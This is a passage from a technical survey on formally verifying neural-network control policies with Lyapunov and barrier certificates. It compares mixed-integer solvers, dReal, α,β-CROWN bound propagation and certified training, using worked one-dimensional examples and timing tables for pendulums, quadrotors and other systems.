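The one-dimensional example is small enough to write out the whole program, here for the box $[-2,2]$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. Let $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so that the candidate is $V(x) = ap + bq$. Let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same quantities at the next state, which is $-1.5p + 0.5q$ and lies between $-3$ and 1. The program is to maximise

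$$(ap' + bq') - 0.9\,(ap + bq)$$

subject to

$$x = p - q,\quad 0 \le p \le 2\beta,\quad 0 \le q \le 2(1-\beta),$$
$$-1.5p + 0.5q = p' - q',\quad 0 \le p' \le \beta',\quad 0 \le q' \le 3(1-\beta'),$$

with $\beta$ and $\beta'$ each 0 or 1. The objective is $V(x^+) - 0.9\,V(x)$, the amount by which a state violates the Lyapunov inequality.

For the rejected candidate with $a = 2.2$ and $b = 1$, the maximum is 0.4, at $x = -2$. The mixed-integer solver returns the worst counterexample in the box, whereas an SMT solver may return any of them. For $a = 1.75$ and $b = 1$, the maximum is 0, at the equilibrium, which proves the inequality on the whole box.

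Here $\beta$ and $\beta'$ have only four combinations, but $N$ binary variables have $2^N$. Solvers avoid trying most of them by first allowing each binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve and whose maximum is never below the true one. The relaxed maximum may be too high, because at $\beta = 0.5$ the constraints allow $p = q = 1$ at $x = 0$, where both should be 0. If the relaxed maximum is positive, the solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, and treats each case the same way. It can drop any case whose relaxed maximum is no higher than the best solution's value so far.

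### The first neural policies verified this way

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used such programs to train and verify a neural policy together with a neural Lyapunov function. They solved one program for the positivity of $V$ and another for its decrease. Because every function in these programs had to be piecewise linear, including the dynamics, they fitted a small network to simulated data and verified the closed loop with this network in place of the physical equations. All their networks used leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

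The method produced policies for a pendulum with two state variables, a planar quadrotor with six and a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve. The longest runs took about three hours for the pendulum, one day for the planar quadrotor and three days for the three-dimensional one. In simulations of the planar quadrotor with its original equations, the neural policy reached the target from 9,996 of 10,000 starting states, while the linear controller LQR reached it from 8,078.

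The proofs apply only to the fitted dynamics, because the programs do not account for the fitting error. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the mean squared error was about $10^{-4}$, roughly a hundred times larger than for the other systems, and a more accurate network would have made the program too large to solve. When Dai and colleagues simulated this quadrotor with its original equations, $V$ sometimes increased, although the trajectories still converged. The solver also has a numerical tolerance, so they accepted a candidate once its worst violation was around $10^{-6}$.

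The number of binary variables grows with the number of units in the networks. In the decrease check for the three-dimensional quadrotor, the dynamics contribute up to 20, the policy 24 and the certificate 72. The certificate has 36 units, and each appears twice, once for the current state and once for the next.

Dai and colleagues also used the program's solution directly for training. Once the solver finds the worst violation, they hold the binary variables fixed and differentiate the maximum with respect to the weights. In the one-dimensional example with $a = 2.2$ and $b = 1$, the maximum is $a - 1.8b$ as long as the worst state stays at $x = -2$, so lowering $a$ or raising $b$ reduces it. On small boxes, their method took 224 seconds for the pendulum, compared with 8.4 seconds for the usual method of collecting counterexamples. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, their method succeeded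 in about 66 hours and the usual method had not finished after five days, though this comparison is based on only three runs.

### Allowing for nonlinear dynamics

Wu and colleagues removed the need for a fitted model by bounding the true dynamics. They divide the region into cells and, for each cell, find one linear function below $f$ and another above it. The program allows the next state to take any value between the two. These values include the true next state, so if the program finds no violation, the inequality holds for the true discrete-time dynamics. If it finds one, the method checks the state against the true dynamics and, if the violation is not real, splits the cell and computes tighter bounds.

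The choice of bounds makes a large difference. On the cell from 0 to 0.5, the fact that the slope of $\sin\theta$ is never steeper than 1 gives $-\theta \le \sin\theta \le \theta$, and these bounds are 1 apart at $\theta = 0.5$. But the sine curve also bends downwards on this cell, so it lies above the line between its endpoints. This tightens the bounds to $0.959\,\theta \le \sin\theta \le \theta$, which are never more than 0.021 apart. On the cell from 0 to 0.25, the same construction reduces the gap to 0.003.

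Wu and colleagues tested the method on discrete-time versions of four systems. Average running times were about 8 seconds for the pendulum and 10 to 14 seconds for the path-following vehicle. The cart-pole, which has four state variables, took up to 1.6 hours. The small aircraft, which has six state variables, took 13 hours on average, but the coding error described earlier undermines that result.

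They also replaced the mixed-integer solver with dReal and left the rest of the method unchanged. On the pendulum, dReal was slightly faster, at 6 seconds. On the vehicle, with a policy first trained by reinforcement learning, every run with the mixed-integer solver succeeded within ten minutes, but no run with dReal did. No dReal run on the cart-pole finished within two hours. Without the gradient search, the mixed-integer solver had to find every counterexample, and the pendulum took more than 300 seconds.

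### Certificates with squared terms

In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended this method to certificates with squared terms, such as quadratic functions and PLNets. The constraints remain linear, but the objective $V(x^+) - V(x)$ becomes the difference of two quadratic expressions, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. Even with every binary variable fixed, the objective may have several local maxima, and the solver has to do extra work to find the highest.

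Their experiments used two versions of an input-convex network, one with a small multiple of $\|x\|_1$ added to keep $V$ positive and the other with a small multiple of $\|x\|_2^2$. On the pendulum, joint training and verification took an average of 93 seconds with the $\|x\|_1$ term and 187 seconds with the $\|x\|_2^2$ term, with about the same number of rounds. One of the five runs with the squared term also failed to verify the training box within the 15-minute limit. The PLNets, which needed only one check, took 57 seconds.

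Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) had already used mixed-integer quadratic programs to verify neural policies in another way. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, they compare a fixed policy with a second one that is slow to compute but known to be stable. If the largest difference between their outputs is small enough, the fixed policy is also stable. This method suits a network trained to imitate a trusted controller, but it can't be used without such a controller.

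### Which problems each method accepts

The mixed-integer methods above apply only to discrete time. They evaluate $V$ at two states, so $V$ can be a ReLU network. The continuous-time condition uses $\nabla V$, which is undefined at a ReLU network's kinks, so the SMT methods use smooth certificates.

| Work | Solver | Time | Dynamics | Activations in the certificate | Most state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
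| Chang and colleagues | dReal | continuous | may include sines and exponentials | tanh | 6 |
| Edwards and colleagues | Z3 or dReal | continuous | polynomial for Z3, more general for dReal | polynomial, tanh, sigmoid, softplus | 8 |
| Dai and colleagues | mixed-integer linear | discrete | a fitted leaky ReLU network | leaky ReLU | 12 |
| Wu and colleagues | mixed-integer linear | discrete | any with linear bounds on each cell | ReLU | 4, or 6 with the flawed aircraft check |
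| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | mixed-integer linear or quadratic | discrete | any with linear bounds on each cell | ReLU, with or without squared terms | 2 |

The last column is a poor way to rank the methods. The eight-variable certificate was linear up to a constant, the twelve-variable proof applies to a fitted model, and the two-variable study included no larger systems. Among nonlinear certificates checked against the original dynamics, the largest sound results in the table are for the six-variable ducted fan of Chang and colleagues and the four-variable cart-pole of Wu and colleagues.

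An interval solver needs more computation as the number of state variables grows, because it has to split more boxes, while a mixed-integer solver needs more as the networks grow, because it has to consider more combinations. With bounded nonlinear dynamics, the mixed-integer method is affected by both the number of state variables and the size of the networks, because it needs a separate program for every cell. For larger problems, Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing the SMT solver with tools designed for neural networks, including those that propagate interval bounds.

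## Checking by bound propagation and branch and bound

Like dReal, the neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds over a box of states and splits the box when the bounds are inconclusive. But its bounds vary linearly with the state, whereas dReal's are constants, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

### One graph for the whole condition

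A computation graph breaks a function into elementary steps, such as additions, products and ReLUs, and records which steps use which results. For the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, the graph contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN treats the graph as a single function $F$ and tries to prove that $F(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in a box. The steps may include sines, exponentials and quotients, so there is no need to fit a piecewise-linear model to the dynamics as Dai and colleagues did.

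A single graph also preserves the fact that the same $x$ enters in several places. Take the one-dimensional example with the certificate $V(x) = 1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let

$$D(x) = V(x) - V(x^+)$$

be the amount by which $V$ falls in one step. On the box $[0.5, 1]$ the next state is $x^+ = -1.5x$. Interval arithmetic finds that $V(x)$ lies between 0.875 and 1.75 and $V(x^+)$ between 0.75 and 1.5. It concludes only that $D \ge 0.875 - 1.5 = -0.625$, which decides nothing. This bound combines the value of $V(x)$ at $x = 0.5$ with the value of $V(x^+)$ at $x = 1$. If the next state is also computed with intervals, as the range of $x$ plus the range of $u$, the bound drops to $-1.125$.

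Linear bounds keep the dependence on $x$. On this box, every ReLU's input keeps the same sign, so each ReLU is exactly linear. Therefore $V(x) = 1.75x$, $V(x^+) = 1.5x$ and $D(x) = 0.25x \ge 0.125$, which proves that $V$ decreases on the whole box.

### A line below and a line above

If the input $z$ of a ReLU unit can range from $\ell < 0$ to $u > 0$, the output is no longer linear. The verifier then encloses it between two lines:

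$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph on $[\ell, u]$. The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope from 0 to 1. With $\ell = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper line is $0.75(z+1)$, which is 0.75 above the ReLU at $z = 0$.

Products need bounds as well, because the dynamics often multiply one quantity by another. If $x$ lies in $[x_0, x_1]$ and $y$ in $[y_0, y_1]$, then $(x-x_0)(y-y_0)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower bound on $xy$ that is linear in $x$ and $y$, and the other three corners of the rectangle give similar bounds. Together they enclose the product:

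$$\max\big(x_0y + y_0x - x_0y_0,\ x_1y + y_1x - x_1y_1\big) \;\le\; xy,$$
$$xy \;\le\; \min\big(x_1y + y_0x - x_1y_0,\ x_0y + y_1x - x_0y_1\big).$$

These are called the McCormick bounds. When both variables range from 0 to 1, they bound the product at $x = y = 0.5$ between 0 and 0.5; the true value is 0.25. The error of the first bound is exactly $(x-x_0)(y-y_0)$, so halving both ranges divides its largest error by four. For smooth curves such as the sine, the verifier uses tangents and lines between endpoints, much as Wu and colleagues did.

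### Working backwards from the output

The verifier combines these lines into one bound on $F$ by working back from the output to the state. At each step, it replaces a quantity with a linear bound in terms of that step's inputs. For a lower bound on $F$, it uses the lower line for quantities with positive coefficients and the upper line for those with negative coefficients.

The box $[-1,1]$ shows the procedure on units whose inputs change sign. Let $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same quantities at the next state. Then

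$$D = 1.75p + q - 1.75p' - q', \qquad x^+ = x - 2.5p + 1.5q.$$

The verifier first needs a range for $x^+$. It finds one by applying the same backward procedure to the part of the graph that ends at $x^+$, which gives $-1.5 \le x^+ \le 1$. The upper lines for the next state are therefore $p' \le 0.4(x^+ + 1.5)$ and $q' \le 0.6(1 - x^+)$. For $p$ and $q$, take lower lines with slope 0. Substituting all four gives

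$$D \ge -0.7(x^+ + 1.5) - 0.6(1 - x^+) = -0.1x^+ - 1.65.$$

The coefficient of $x^+$ is negative, so the next substitution needs an upper bound on $x^+$. With $p \ge 0$ and $q \le 0.5(1-x)$, it is $x^+ \le 0.25x + 0.75$. The result is

$$D \ge -0.025x - 1.725,$$

whose smallest value on the box is $-1.75$, at $x = 1$. A linear function of several variables also takes its minimum over a box at a corner, so this last step is always easy.

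The bound is much tighter than the $-7.875$ that interval arithmetic gives, but still far below the true minimum of 0. No method can prove $D > 0$ on this box, because $D(0) = 0$. Splitting the box at 0 proves $D \ge 0$, because $D = 0.25x$ on the right half and $D = -0.125x$ on the left half, and the linear bounds are exact on both.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The verifier can spend more time tightening the bounds by adjusting the lower slopes $\alpha$ with gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so this doesn't risk a false proof. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, and the β refers to multipliers that the tool uses when it splits on a unit instead of a state variable. Such a split treats the cases $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ separately, and the multipliers incorporate each case's constraint on $z$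 into the bound.

### Where to split

A run usually begins with a gradient search for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the verifier computes one bound for the whole box. If that bound is inconclusive, it starts splitting the box. It also searches the smaller boxes for counterexamples, which are easier to find there. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, the answer "unknown".

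The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to take the linear bound $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$ and halve the side with the largest value of $|a_i|(u_i - \ell_i)$, which is how much the bound changes along that side. If the sides have lengths 1 and 4 and the coefficients are 10 and 0.5, these values are 10 and 2, so this rule halves the shorter side.

Yang and colleagues changed the rule to favour cuts through the equilibrium. In the one-dimensional example, repeatedly halving the box $[-1, 2]$ never produces a cut at 0, because 0 lies a third of the way along, so one box always contains 0 in its interior. The upper lines for $p'$ and $q'$ are above zero at the equilibrium, so the lower bound on $D$ there stays negative however small the box becomes. On $[-w, w]$ the bound is $-1.75w$, so with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ the box passes once $w$ is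 below about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. Cutting at 0 removes the need for a tolerance.

### Conditions joined by "or"

The threshold condition from the earlier section requires that $V$ decreases and the next state stays in the box, or else that $V(x) \ge \rho$. The verifier rewrites it as two conditions that must both hold:

- $V$ decreases fast enough, or $V(x) \ge \rho$.
- The next state stays in the box, or $V(x) \ge \rho$.

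It computes bounds for both alternatives of an "or" together, and it can discard a box as soon as one alternative is certain to hold throughout the box. Any formula built from "and" and "or" can be rewritten as a list of such "or" conditions.

A condition with two alternatives may hold at every state in a box even though neither alternative holds on the whole box. In the one-dimensional example with the region of interest $[-2,2]$, the next state stays in the region for positive $x$ up to $4/3$. With the largest valid threshold, $\rho = 7/3$, the other alternative, $V(x) \ge \rho$, holds only from $4/3$ onward, so a box that contains $4/3$ in its interior must be split exactly there. With $\rho = 2.25$, $V(x) \ge \rho$ holds from about 1.286, so both alternatives hold between 1.286 and 1.333. Any box narrower than this overlap satisfies one of them throughout. Accepting a slightly smaller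 guaranteed set can therefore make verification much easier.

### Bounding gradients in continuous time

In continuous time, the Lyapunov condition contains $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))$, so the verifier also has to bound a gradient. α,β-CROWN adds steps to the graph that compute the gradient by the chain rule, then bounds the enlarged graph in the usual way. For a certificate with one hidden layer of tanh units, $V(x) = \sum_k w_k \tanh(z_k)$ with $z = Wx + b$, the added steps compute

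$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(z_k)\big)\,W_{kj}.$$

The new nonlinear function is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, a bell-shaped curve. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* derives bounding lines for this curve directly, because the errors would add up if the verifier combined lines for tanh with lines for the square. Near its peak the curve bends downwards, so the line between two endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above. In the tails the curve bends upwards, so the line between endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below. If an interval includes an inflection point, the method chooses tangents that do not cross the curve.

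The verifier must then multiply the gradient by the dynamics, which adds one product for each state variable. For $\dot x = -x$ and $V = x^2$, the product is $2x \cdot (-x)$. On $[0.5, 1]$, its two McCormick upper bounds are $2 - 4x$ and $0.5 - 2x$. Only $0.5 - 2x$ proves that $V$ decreases, because $2 - 4x$ reaches 0 at $x = 0.5$. *Two-Stage Learning* gives these products as the reason its continuous-time proofs do not extend easily to more variables.

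### How fast it is

Yang and colleagues also timed α,β-CROWN against the mixed-integer check in Wu and colleagues' code, using networks they had trained with that code.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Small aircraft | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

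Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum went into starting the program, so the two smallest systems are of little use for comparing the methods. For the aircraft, both checks covered only the reduced region left by the coding error described earlier. The cart-pole is the most informative case, and there the speedup was about 3.5 times. Part of that speedup may come from the threshold condition, which is easier to prove than decrease on the whole box.

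The reported gains over dReal are much larger. *Two-Stage Learning* compared the tools on continuous-time systems with two state variables.

| System | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 10,000 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 430 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 410 |
| Double integrator | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Vehicle, tight steering limit | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
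| Vehicle, loose steering limit | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |

The paper summarises these results as a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, although its lowest ratio is 30. It does not state dReal's precision setting or the hardware, and both affect the ratios. The α,β-CROWN times are nearly identical, which suggests that start-up took most of the time here too.

On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer, and α,β-CROWN took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours. This is more than the 129 seconds in the discrete-time comparison, but the networks differed and the certified region was more than 10,000 times larger. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to verify only the thin band needed to prove invariance.

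*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of verifiers from an annual competition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The ranking adds up scores from many benchmarks, including image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the tools verify Lyapunov conditions.

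The scoring penalises false proofs heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed.

Two other rules affect control problems. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not describe a property that applies the same network twice, as the Lyapunov condition does with $V$, so such a condition had to be packed into a single larger network. Version 2.0 removes this restriction. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which would exclude the 21-hour cart-pole proof.

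### The limit set by dimension

The number of small boxes multiplies with every state variable, as the grid points did in simulation. A proof that needs each side cut into 32 pieces requires about a billion boxes for six variables and $10^{18}$ for 12. A processor that bounded a million boxes per second would finish the six-variable case in 18 minutes and the 12-variable case in more than 36,000 years. Real runs need fewer boxes because the verifier splits only where the bounds are inconclusive, but the number still grows exponentially.

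The largest proof by Yang and colleagues is the 8.9-hour check of the quadrotor with lidar. It involves eight variables, four of which are estimation errors, and every variable stays within $\pm 0.63$. Yang and colleagues name the number of dimensions as the main remaining obstacle to rigorous certification.

More accurate bounds can reduce the growth. Wei and colleagues expand the function $\Phi$ that must be nonnegative around the midpoint $m$ of a box. Let $v$ be the vector of the box's half-widths. If $\Phi$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then everywhere in the box

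$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(m) - K\|v\|.$$

If $H$ bounds the size of the second derivatives, then also

$$\Phi(x) \ge \Phi(m) - |\nabla\Phi(m)|\cdot v - \tfrac12 H\|v\|^2,$$

where $|\nabla\Phi(m)|$ contains the absolute values of the partial derivatives. A third bound uses the second derivatives at the midpoint and a limit on the third derivatives. The algorithm takes the best of the bounds that apply.

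The advantage of using derivatives is that the uncertain term shrinks with the square of the box's size. Determining the minimum of $\Phi$ to within $\delta$ takes on the order of $(K/\delta)^n$ boxes in the worst case with the $K$ bound and $(H/\delta)^{n/2}$ with the $H$ bound, where $n$ is the number of state variables. The second exponent is half the first but still grows with $n$. If both ratios are 100 and $n = 6$, the counts are $10^{12}$ and $10^6$ boxes, ignoring constants that depend on $n$.

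This requires a usable value of $H$, but for ordinary networks the known bounds on second derivatives grow quickly with depth. Wei and colleagues therefore use Lipschitz networks, whose layers cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. The second-derivative bound for these networks grows only linearly with depth. The decrease condition has kinks where the policy reaches the motor's limits, so it needs a separate bound.

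Tests of the method used systems with bounded disturbances and ran on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The next table gives the times for checking a two-layer certificate's decrease condition outside a small ball.

| System | State variables | dReal | Higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 989 s, with two of four runs over 1 h | 0.7 s |
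| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | 8.4 min |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h |

The graphics card explains only part of the gain. On an ordinary processor, the same algorithm took 89 seconds for the cart-pole and 1.9 hours for the planar quadrotor, still well below dReal's limits. Dimension still matters a lot. In the last three rows, adding two variables multiplied the time by 38, and adding two more multiplied it by 68, although the systems differ in other ways too. Depth matters too, since a four-layer certificate for the cart-pole took 78 seconds.

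The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less conclusive. On the decrease condition, α,β-CROWN produced a usable result only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds. On four other systems its bounds contained invalid numbers, and on the robot arm it stopped with an internal error. Both tools could check that the certificate is positive. For the quadrotor, this check took the higher-order method 0.8 seconds and α,β-CROWN 14 seconds, but for the arm the times were closer, at 9.1 and 11.2 seconds. α,β-CROWN had a slightly easier task in these tests because it excluded a cube around the equilibrium instead of the ball inside that cube.

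Lowering the limit on how fast the certificate may change also shortened the checks. Halving it cut the time for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues caution against lowering it too far. Very small gradients make training harder, and part of the speedup occurs only because a fixed tolerance is larger relative to the values of a flatter certificate.

Some large systems consist of many small ones, such as a line of vehicles in which each reacts to the one ahead. Here one can avoid a box over all the variables by giving each subsystem its own certificate $V_i$. Suppose that at every step

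$$V_i(x_i^+) \le (1-\kappa)\,V_i(x_i) + \gamma \max_j V_j(x_j),$$

where $j$ ranges over the subsystems that directly affect subsystem $i$, and $0 \le \gamma < \kappa < 1$. Let $M$ be the largest of all the $V_i$. Each term on the right is at most the corresponding multiple of $M$, so after one step $M$ has shrunk at least to $(1-\kappa+\gamma)M$. The whole system therefore converges, provided the inequalities hold throughout an invariant set.

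For 20 vehicles with two variables each, a single certificate would involve 40 variables, while each of these inequalities involves at most four. If the vehicles are identical, one check covers every vehicle that follows another. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* uses neural certificates that limit the influence of neighbours in a similar way. The method depends on weak coupling. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\kappa$, the argument fails even when the whole system is stable. The method also doesn't help with a single quadrotor, whose 12 variables do not separate into weakly connected groups.

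## Training on the verifier's own bounds

Training against a gradient search can remove every violation the search finds without making the network easy to verify. Yang and colleagues trained their policy for a quadrotor with lidar in 7.5 minutes, but the proof took 8.9 hours. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to training that reduces violations at single states but never computes the tight bounds over boxes of states that the verifier needs.

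### Why a correct network can be slow to verify

Let $g(x)$ measure how far a state violates the conditions, so that a proof requires $g(x) \le 0$ on the whole box. Suppose that

$$g(x) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.1,$$

where two separate units happen to have the same input. The two terms cancel, so $g$ is $-0.1$ everywhere, whatever the value of $k$. There are no counterexamples, and training on them would leave $k$ alone.

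The verifier bounds each unit separately. On $[-1,1]$ it places the line $0.5(x+1)$ above the first unit and, at best, the line $0.5x$ below the second. Its upper bound on $g$ is therefore $0.5k - 0.1$. With $k = 0.1$ the bound is $-0.05$, which proves the condition in one pass. With $k = 10$ it is 4.9, so the verifier has to split the box. A box of half-width $w$ around the kink at 0 passes only if $w \le 0.2/k$, which is 0.02 for $k = 10$.

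In one dimension only one box contains the kink, but in six dimensions the kink is a five-dimensional surface. If that surface runs at an angle to the walls, covering it takes on the order of $50^5$, or 300 million, boxes of this size.

Weights in trained networks rarely cancel exactly, but large weights that nearly cancel have the same effect. The weight penalty in the loss of Yang and colleagues discourages all large weights, whether or not they make a bound fail. If the loss contains the bound itself, training lowers $k$ only as far as the proof requires, which is 0.2 in this example.

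### Boxes as training data

Training on guaranteed bounds is known as certified training. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, to guarantee that small changes to an image don't change its label. Each bound then covers only a small neighbourhood of one image. A Lyapunov condition has to hold on the whole region of interest, and a single bound over all of it would be too loose to be useful. Shi and colleagues therefore split the region during training, and call the method CT-BaB, for certified training with branch and bound:

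1. Cut the region of interest into a grid of boxes, between about 12,000 and 58,000 in their experiments.
2. Compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each box, and adjust the policy and certificate to lower the bounds that are above zero.
3. After each pass through the data, halve every box whose bound is still above zero. Choose the side to cut by computing the loss of the two halves for each option and taking the lowest.
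4. When training ends, give the final list of boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits them further where necessary.

The second step needs the gradient of a bound with respect to the network's weights. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary training software can compute this gradient because bound propagation uses only standard operations such as matrix multiplication. They cite this as a practical advantage over solvers like dReal.

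If $D$ is the current list of boxes and $\overline g(b)$ the upper bound on box $b$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\overline g(b)+\epsilon\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g(x_b)+\epsilon\big)\Big) + L_{\mathrm{region}}.$$

Here $x_b$ is the worst state that ten steps of PGD find in the box, so the new loss still includes a search for counterexamples. This term helps training remove real violations quickly, including those in boxes where the bound is still loose. Its weight $\lambda$ is only $10^{-4}$, the same value as the margin $\epsilon$.

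The last term keeps the guaranteed region from collapsing. It is computed on random states from the region of interest. If the share of these states with $V(x)$ below the threshold is less than a chosen target, the term penalises states with higher values of $V$. Unlike the baseline's recipe, this doesn't require an LQR solution to choose the states.

An earlier method, *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), also splits boxes inside the loop, but it adds only their centre points to the training data. This doesn't help if the centre already satisfies the condition and only the bound fails. In the example above, the centre has $g = -0.1$, so training on it would leave $k$ unchanged.

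### Faster checks, slower training

Shi and colleagues compared their method with the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues.

| System | State variables | Counterexamples: training | Counterexamples: final check | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle, loose steering limit | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s |
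| Pendulum with state estimator | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h |

For the planar quadrotor, the extra training time exceeded the time saved in the final check, so the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. With lidar, the total fell from 9.02 to 2.8 hours. CT-BaB also certified larger regions in both cases, so the total times understate its advantage.

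The final check is faster because the networks are easier to verify and because the verifier uses the saved boxes. The planar quadrotor results show the effect of each. Without the saved boxes, the check took 144 seconds, about 27 times faster than the baseline, and using the boxes made it another three times faster. (Li and colleagues report only a fivefold speedup for this system and don't give the running times.) With lidar, the check without saved boxes had not finished after 12 hours. The task was harder because the region was much larger than the baseline's, but here the speedup depends on the boxes. Using the boxes doesn't weaken the proof, because together they cover the region of interest and the verifier must prove the condition on each one.

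Splitting during training left relatively few hard boxes, but these took a lot of computation. For the quadrotor with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to 20.4 million, and the bounds already proved the condition on 94% of them. To settle the remaining 1.2 million, α,β-CROWN visited 2.7 billion smaller boxes, more than 2,200 for each. For the planar quadrotor, it visited about 120 for each remaining box.

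The method also produced a verified policy for the small aircraft, on which Wu and colleagues' corrected code had failed. The final check took 16 seconds. But for the aircraft, the cart-pole and both quadrotors, the certificate was again a quadratic function, and the hidden layers of the other networks had only eight units each.

### How much larger the regions are

For the quadrotor with lidar, Shi and colleagues report a guaranteed region 164 times larger than the baseline's. This is a ratio of volumes in eight dimensions, so widening the baseline's region by a factor of $164^{1/8}$, or about 1.9, in every direction would give the same increase. The next table applies this conversion to four systems. It also compares the certified share of the region of interest with the share that would be filled by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside that region.

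| System | State variables | Volume relative to baseline | Factor per dimension | Certified share of the box | Largest ellipsoid in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 88% | 79% |
| Pendulum with state estimator | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 52% | 31% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 164 | 1.9 | 0.11% | 1.6% |

Volume shares shrink with dimension even for well-shaped sets, so a share of 0.11% is not necessarily negligible. The certified region for the quadrotor with lidar has the same volume as the largest ellipsoid that fits in the box, scaled to 72% of its width. The corresponding figure is 71% for the planar quadrotor and 38% for the baseline's region with lidar. These figures describe only volume, and a long, thin region with the same volume could reach much less far in some directions.

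The regions also filled a much smaller share of the box than the training target. For both quadrotors, the loss penalised any region that filled less than 10% of the box.

### When zero loss is the proof

CT-BaB still needs a separate verification step at the end. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove this step in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. They train a barrier function $B$ that has to decrease along trajectories only where $B = 0$. Each term of the loss penalises a guaranteed bound on one of the barrier conditions over a whole set, so a loss of exactly zero proves the system is safe.

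The decrease condition is the hardest to bound, because the states with $B = 0$ change whenever training changes the weights. Therefore, in every training step, the method splits the state space, discards the pieces where its bounds rule out $B = 0$, and bounds the rate of change of $B$ on the rest. It represents the pieces as zonotopes, which are images of a cube under a linear map and can fit slanted shapes more tightly than boxes can.

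Set-based training succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. Fossil, the counterexample-guided tool described earlier, succeeded in every run on ten of the benchmarks. On one system with eight variables, Fossil took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs, while set-based training took one second. Fossil was faster on four benchmarks in the paper's results, although the paper describes it as consistently slower. On one of those four, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

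The benchmarks are also easier than their dimensions suggest. None has a neural policy in the closed loop. For every system with more than three variables, the network had a single linear layer, so the certificate was a linear function plus a constant. On four of the benchmarks, Fossil passed its first check in every run, so there were no repeated rounds to avoid.

The perfect success rate also depended on choosing the network and the splitting scheme for each benchmark. In separate tests on the benchmark that took 19 seconds, eight of twelve combinations never succeeded, and the best succeeded in 90% of runs.

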